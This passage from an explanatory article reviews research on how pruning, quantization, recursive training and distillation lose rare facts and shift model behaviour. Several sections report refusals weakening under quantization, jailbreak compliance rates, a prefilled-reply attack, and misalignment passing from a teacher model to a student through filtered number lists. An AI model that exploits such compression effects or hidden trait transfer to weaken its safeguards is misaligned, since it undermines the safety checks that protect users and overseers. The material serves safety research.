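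The pruning procedure may matter too. Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks during training, so the remaining weights could adapt, and training would have favoured common examples. Wu and colleagues pruned finished models without retraining them. The procedure can't be the whole explanation, though, because Khalid and colleagues found that pruning harmed rare classes more whether or not training followed.

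Difficulty may matter more than rarity. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) pruned two kinds of text classifier with eight methods. The pruned and unpruned versions disagreed about texts from both common and rare classes. Except in the most common classes, the number of disagreements was roughly proportional to the size of the class. The disputed texts tended to be longer and harder to read. In an image collection, the rare classes may also be the hard ones, but text about a rare subject can be easy to read, such as a short question about an obscure chemist.

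### New errors and shifting stereotypes

A compressed model can keep its overall accuracy while many of its individual answers change. Under mild compression, 22% to 35% of the PopQA answers that had been correct became wrong, even in settings where overall accuracy was stable. In those settings, other answers must have changed from wrong to right.

The compressed models often gave these new wrong answers with some confidence. Wu and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities so that answers with a confidence of 0.5 would be right about half the time. Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in newly wrong answers was 0.4 to 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 26% of the questions correctly before compression, so these errors would look more reliable than a typical answer. Confidence was usually somewhat higher for errors about popular subjects, though not in every model.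 Confidence fell close to zero under some of the most severe compression, where the models could answer almost nothing.

Averages can also hide changes in stereotyping. WinoBias tests how a model links pronouns to occupations. Quantizing one model to 3 bits with one method raised its preference for the stereotypical answer by about 6 percentage points in sentences about men and lowered it by about 4 points in sentences about women, while the overall score barely changed. A slight general preference for "he" could produce both changes, because "he" fits the stereotype of a mechanic but not of a nurse.

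Larger shifts in narrower groups are harder to interpret. Under one kind of pruning, the preference for the stereotypical answer about secretaries fell by 53 points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 78. Wu and colleagues picked this out as one of the largest changes among many occupations, so the true effect is probably smaller. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether compression makes models more biased, partly because they measured bias in different ways.

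### Refusals in smaller copies

Refusals might be especially vulnerable, since safety training can instil them with very few examples. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of models and storage formats, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while a standard measure of answer quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was 68 points, in a version of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample text to choose the rounded values. But with the formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, refusals changed by less than 3 points at 4 bits or more, as scored by a judge model.

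Kaya found that 4-bit rounding can make a model refuse more or less often. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the original Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 18% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24%. In Llama 3.2 3B, rounding reduced compliance with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, from 45% to 35%. The rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. A third model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies after correction for multiple tests.

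To find out why, Kaya calculated the exact error that rounding introduced into each weight, then built copies with these errors shuffled or replaced by random errors of the same size. These copies varied, but on average their refusals barely changed. Reversing the sign of every error tended to move behaviour in the opposite direction, and doubling or halving the errors roughly doubled or halved the effect. Halving the errors made Llama comply with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often, while its ability to predict ordinary replies hardly changed.

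Random errors of the same size did not weaken refusals, so the effect depends on the particular errors, not simply on refusals being more fragile than other behaviour. This may explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that a 4-bit method called AWQ cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusals by 23 points, while Kaya found no significant change with the same model and method. The two audits used different software and different harmful requests.

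While writing, a model also keeps a temporary store of numbers about earlier tokens, called the KV cache, which developers can quantize without changing the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), storing these numbers with 3 bits lowered refusals from 52% to 33% in DeepSeek 7B but raised them from 65% to 77% in Llama 3.1 8B. With 2 bits, refusals fell in every model, usually by a lot. A small change in the refusal rate could hide a larger change in which requests a model refused. With 4 bits, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell by only 2 points, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused.

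Pruning can also weaken refusals. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), after a standard method pruned 30% of Llama 2 7B Chat, the model accepted 35% of the requests it should have refused. Protecting the parts of the network most involved in refusals reduced that share to 22%.

Other abilities can be even more fragile. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. When Llama 3.2 1B lost two of its 16 layers, its score on a test of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones fell from 0.83 to about 0.62. Refusing everything, or nothing, would score 0.5. The same model could no longer call software tools correctly at all, and it kept only 7% of its mathematics score. Tool use and mathematics collapsed in all four models. A likely reason is that these tasks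 require a long series of exact steps, whereas a refusal mostly requires the right opening words.

### What sampling loses

When developers train a model on another model's output, rare content can disappear even if the new model is just as large. The new training data are a finite sample of what the first model might have written. Suppose an item makes up one in *n* of the first model's outputs, and the developer collects *n* outputs. The probability that the item is absent is

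(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻¹ = 37%.

An item expected to appear three times in the training data is absent with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. If an isolated fact is missing from the data, the next model cannot learn it, and neither can models trained on that model's output.

The table extends this calculation to several generations. It assumes that each model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly and that each new dataset completely replaces the last.

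| Copies expected in the first new dataset | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 30 | practically 0% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The average number of copies per original item stays the same because the surviving items become more common. After ten generations, only 16% of the items expected to appear once remain, with an average of about six copies each. Real models would probably lose more, since they fail to learn facts below the threshold frequency.

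*Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety that comes from repeatedly training on model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. According to *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), rare patterns usually fade first, while average performance still looks stable, and the output becomes noticeably narrower and less accurate only later.

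The standard mathematical model of this process fits a bell curve to *n* numbers, draws *n* new numbers from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread, eventually shrinks to zero. With 200 numbers per generation, it typically falls by about half a percent each time and takes about 140 generations to halve.

### Does keeping real data prevent collapse?

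Developers don't have to throw away the original data. If they keep it and add each new generation's output, the variance no longer shrinks to zero. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved this for the bell-curve model, as Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. The expected variance settles at a fixed share of the original,

α = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

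That share is 99% for 200 numbers per generation and still 84% for ten. Ott strengthened some of these results and showed that such simple models collapse unless developers retain the data or increase the amount quickly enough.

Keeping the original data helps less to preserve a fact that a model has stored but rarely outputs. The fact remains in the original text, but few generated documents mention it. If nine generations each add as much text as the original corpus and never mention the fact, its share of the data falls to a tenth of what it was. By Gu and colleagues' measurements, a model would then have to be six to seven times larger to learn it.

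Filtering the generated data can cause collapse even when developers keep the original data. Qiao and colleagues studied filters that always favour samples close to one ideal, such as a hospital might use to keep only the synthetic records that most resemble its own patients. They proved that under such filters the variance shrinks to zero, roughly as a power of the number of generations.

In a simple version of this, each generation draws numbers from a bell curve and keeps only the middle half. The numbers it keeps have just 14% of the curve's variance. If each generation adds as many selected numbers as there were in the original data, the variance of the whole collection after *t* generations is about

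Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ × (1 − 0.86/(t + 1)).

The variance falls to 57% of its original value after one generation, 14% after ten and 2% after 100. The original numbers all remain in the collection, but after 100 generations they make up less than 1% of it. Keeping the share of real data fixed would prevent this. For example, if half the collection always had the original spread, the variance could never fall below half its original value.

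The proof assumes bell curves and a filter with a fixed ideal, so it doesn't show how fast a language model would lose variety. But selecting the replies that raters or a reward model prefer has a similar effect, because it also favours one kind of answer. Qiao and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which several institutions build a shared reference for their filters without exchanging raw data. This slowed the loss of variety in their experiments.

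Forecasting the loss of a particular rare group usually means training many chains of models, which takes a lot of computation. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) present a method that takes less. In their main experiments, each model trains on 128 examples, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. They train separate models for just one generation, on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model then generates the rare group. From these results, they can calculate how the number of rare examples is likely to change over several generations. If the group makes up 5% of real data and a generation includes 64 fresh real examples, the probability that none belongs to the group is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. With 40 fresh real examples, it is about 13%.

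For nine of ten simple generators, the predicted risk of collapse after six rounds differed from the observed risk by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points. The average error was 16 points for the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a rare group can seem to survive while its typical members become less common. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The same could happen to a dialect if models kept producing text that a classifier recognised as the dialect but few native speakers would write.

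### Are smaller languages affected first?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that model collapse will first harm languages and communities with little text online. The sampling calculation supports part of this argument. If a language has a thousandth as much text as English, an expression that appears 3,000 times in the English data might have a counterpart that appears three times. One round of sampling would remove the counterpart 5% of the time and the English expression almost never.

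The share of synthetic text also matters. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that smaller languages may have a higher share, because models make text easy to produce everywhere, while the amount people write online depends more on a community's resources. They also argue that these communities have the fewest resources to collect more real text. In one theoretical model they cite, if a tenth of the data is synthetic, reaching the same low error takes ten times as much data. But they accept that if the share of synthetic text were the same in every language, languages with plenty of data might even be affected more at first.

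There is already some evidence of the problem in real data. Deas and colleagues found machine-like documents among web text classified as African American English, which suggests that synthetic text can make up much of the little data available for a language variety. The finding doesn't show that models trained on these documents have collapsed.

Jarvis and colleagues support this with a much less convincing experiment. They used GPT-2, an old model trained mainly on English, to measure how predictable sentences in several languages were. Sentences in Indonesian and Albanian were harder to predict than those in English and French. When the researchers added text generated by GPT-2 to each set, measured predictability changed the most for the less predictable languages. But text that a model generates is usually easy for the same model to predict, so adding it would produce this change without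 any new training. Swedish and Polish were affected most, and neither is an obvious example of a language with few resources. The researchers call the result preliminary.

Context also protects a model from losing a whole language. When a user writes in Albanian, an answer in Albanian becomes much more likely, even if little of the training data is in that language. The model is more likely to lose content within the language, such as local facts, regional expressions and uncommon views.

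### Losses in distillation

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a smaller model with similar abilities. If the student learns only from text the teacher has written, rare answers may again be missing from the sample. Suppose the teacher gives a minority answer to a question 1% of the time. If the developer collects 100 answers to that question, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the minority answer. The developer can avoid this loss by training on the teacher's probabilities, because every example then trains the student to give the minority answer a probability of 1%, but someone copying a commercial model often has only its text.

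The student's size also limits which facts it learns. A smaller model has a higher threshold frequency, so a fact that is common enough for the teacher to learn may be too rare for the student, even if the teacher's text mentions it as often as the original data did. The developer can have the teacher write more about such facts, but must first decide which ones to preserve.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

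A teacher can also pass on a trait that its outputs never mention. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't in the required numerical format, then trained another copy of the same model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

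Harmful traits passed on in the same way, and screening the training text for harmful content would not have prevented this. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, as in the experiments by Betley and colleagues, and had it generate numbers. They then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

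The transfer depended on the student and teacher starting from the same or closely matched weights. Numbers from one kind of model generally had no effect on another kind. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason, which is easiest to follow for a teacher whose weights differ from the student's by a small change, δ. On any input *x*, their outputs then differ by about J(x)δ, where J(x) describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by

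η J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ.

The overlap between this change and δ is η‖J(x)δ‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change in weights, and usually moves it closer. The argument would fail if the two models started from unrelated weights, because the same weight would do different things in each.

The proof covers only a small step, but the experiments suggest that the effect can last through ordinary fine-tuning. The effect requires training, since the student did not pick up the trait when the researchers put the teacher's numbers in its prompt instead.
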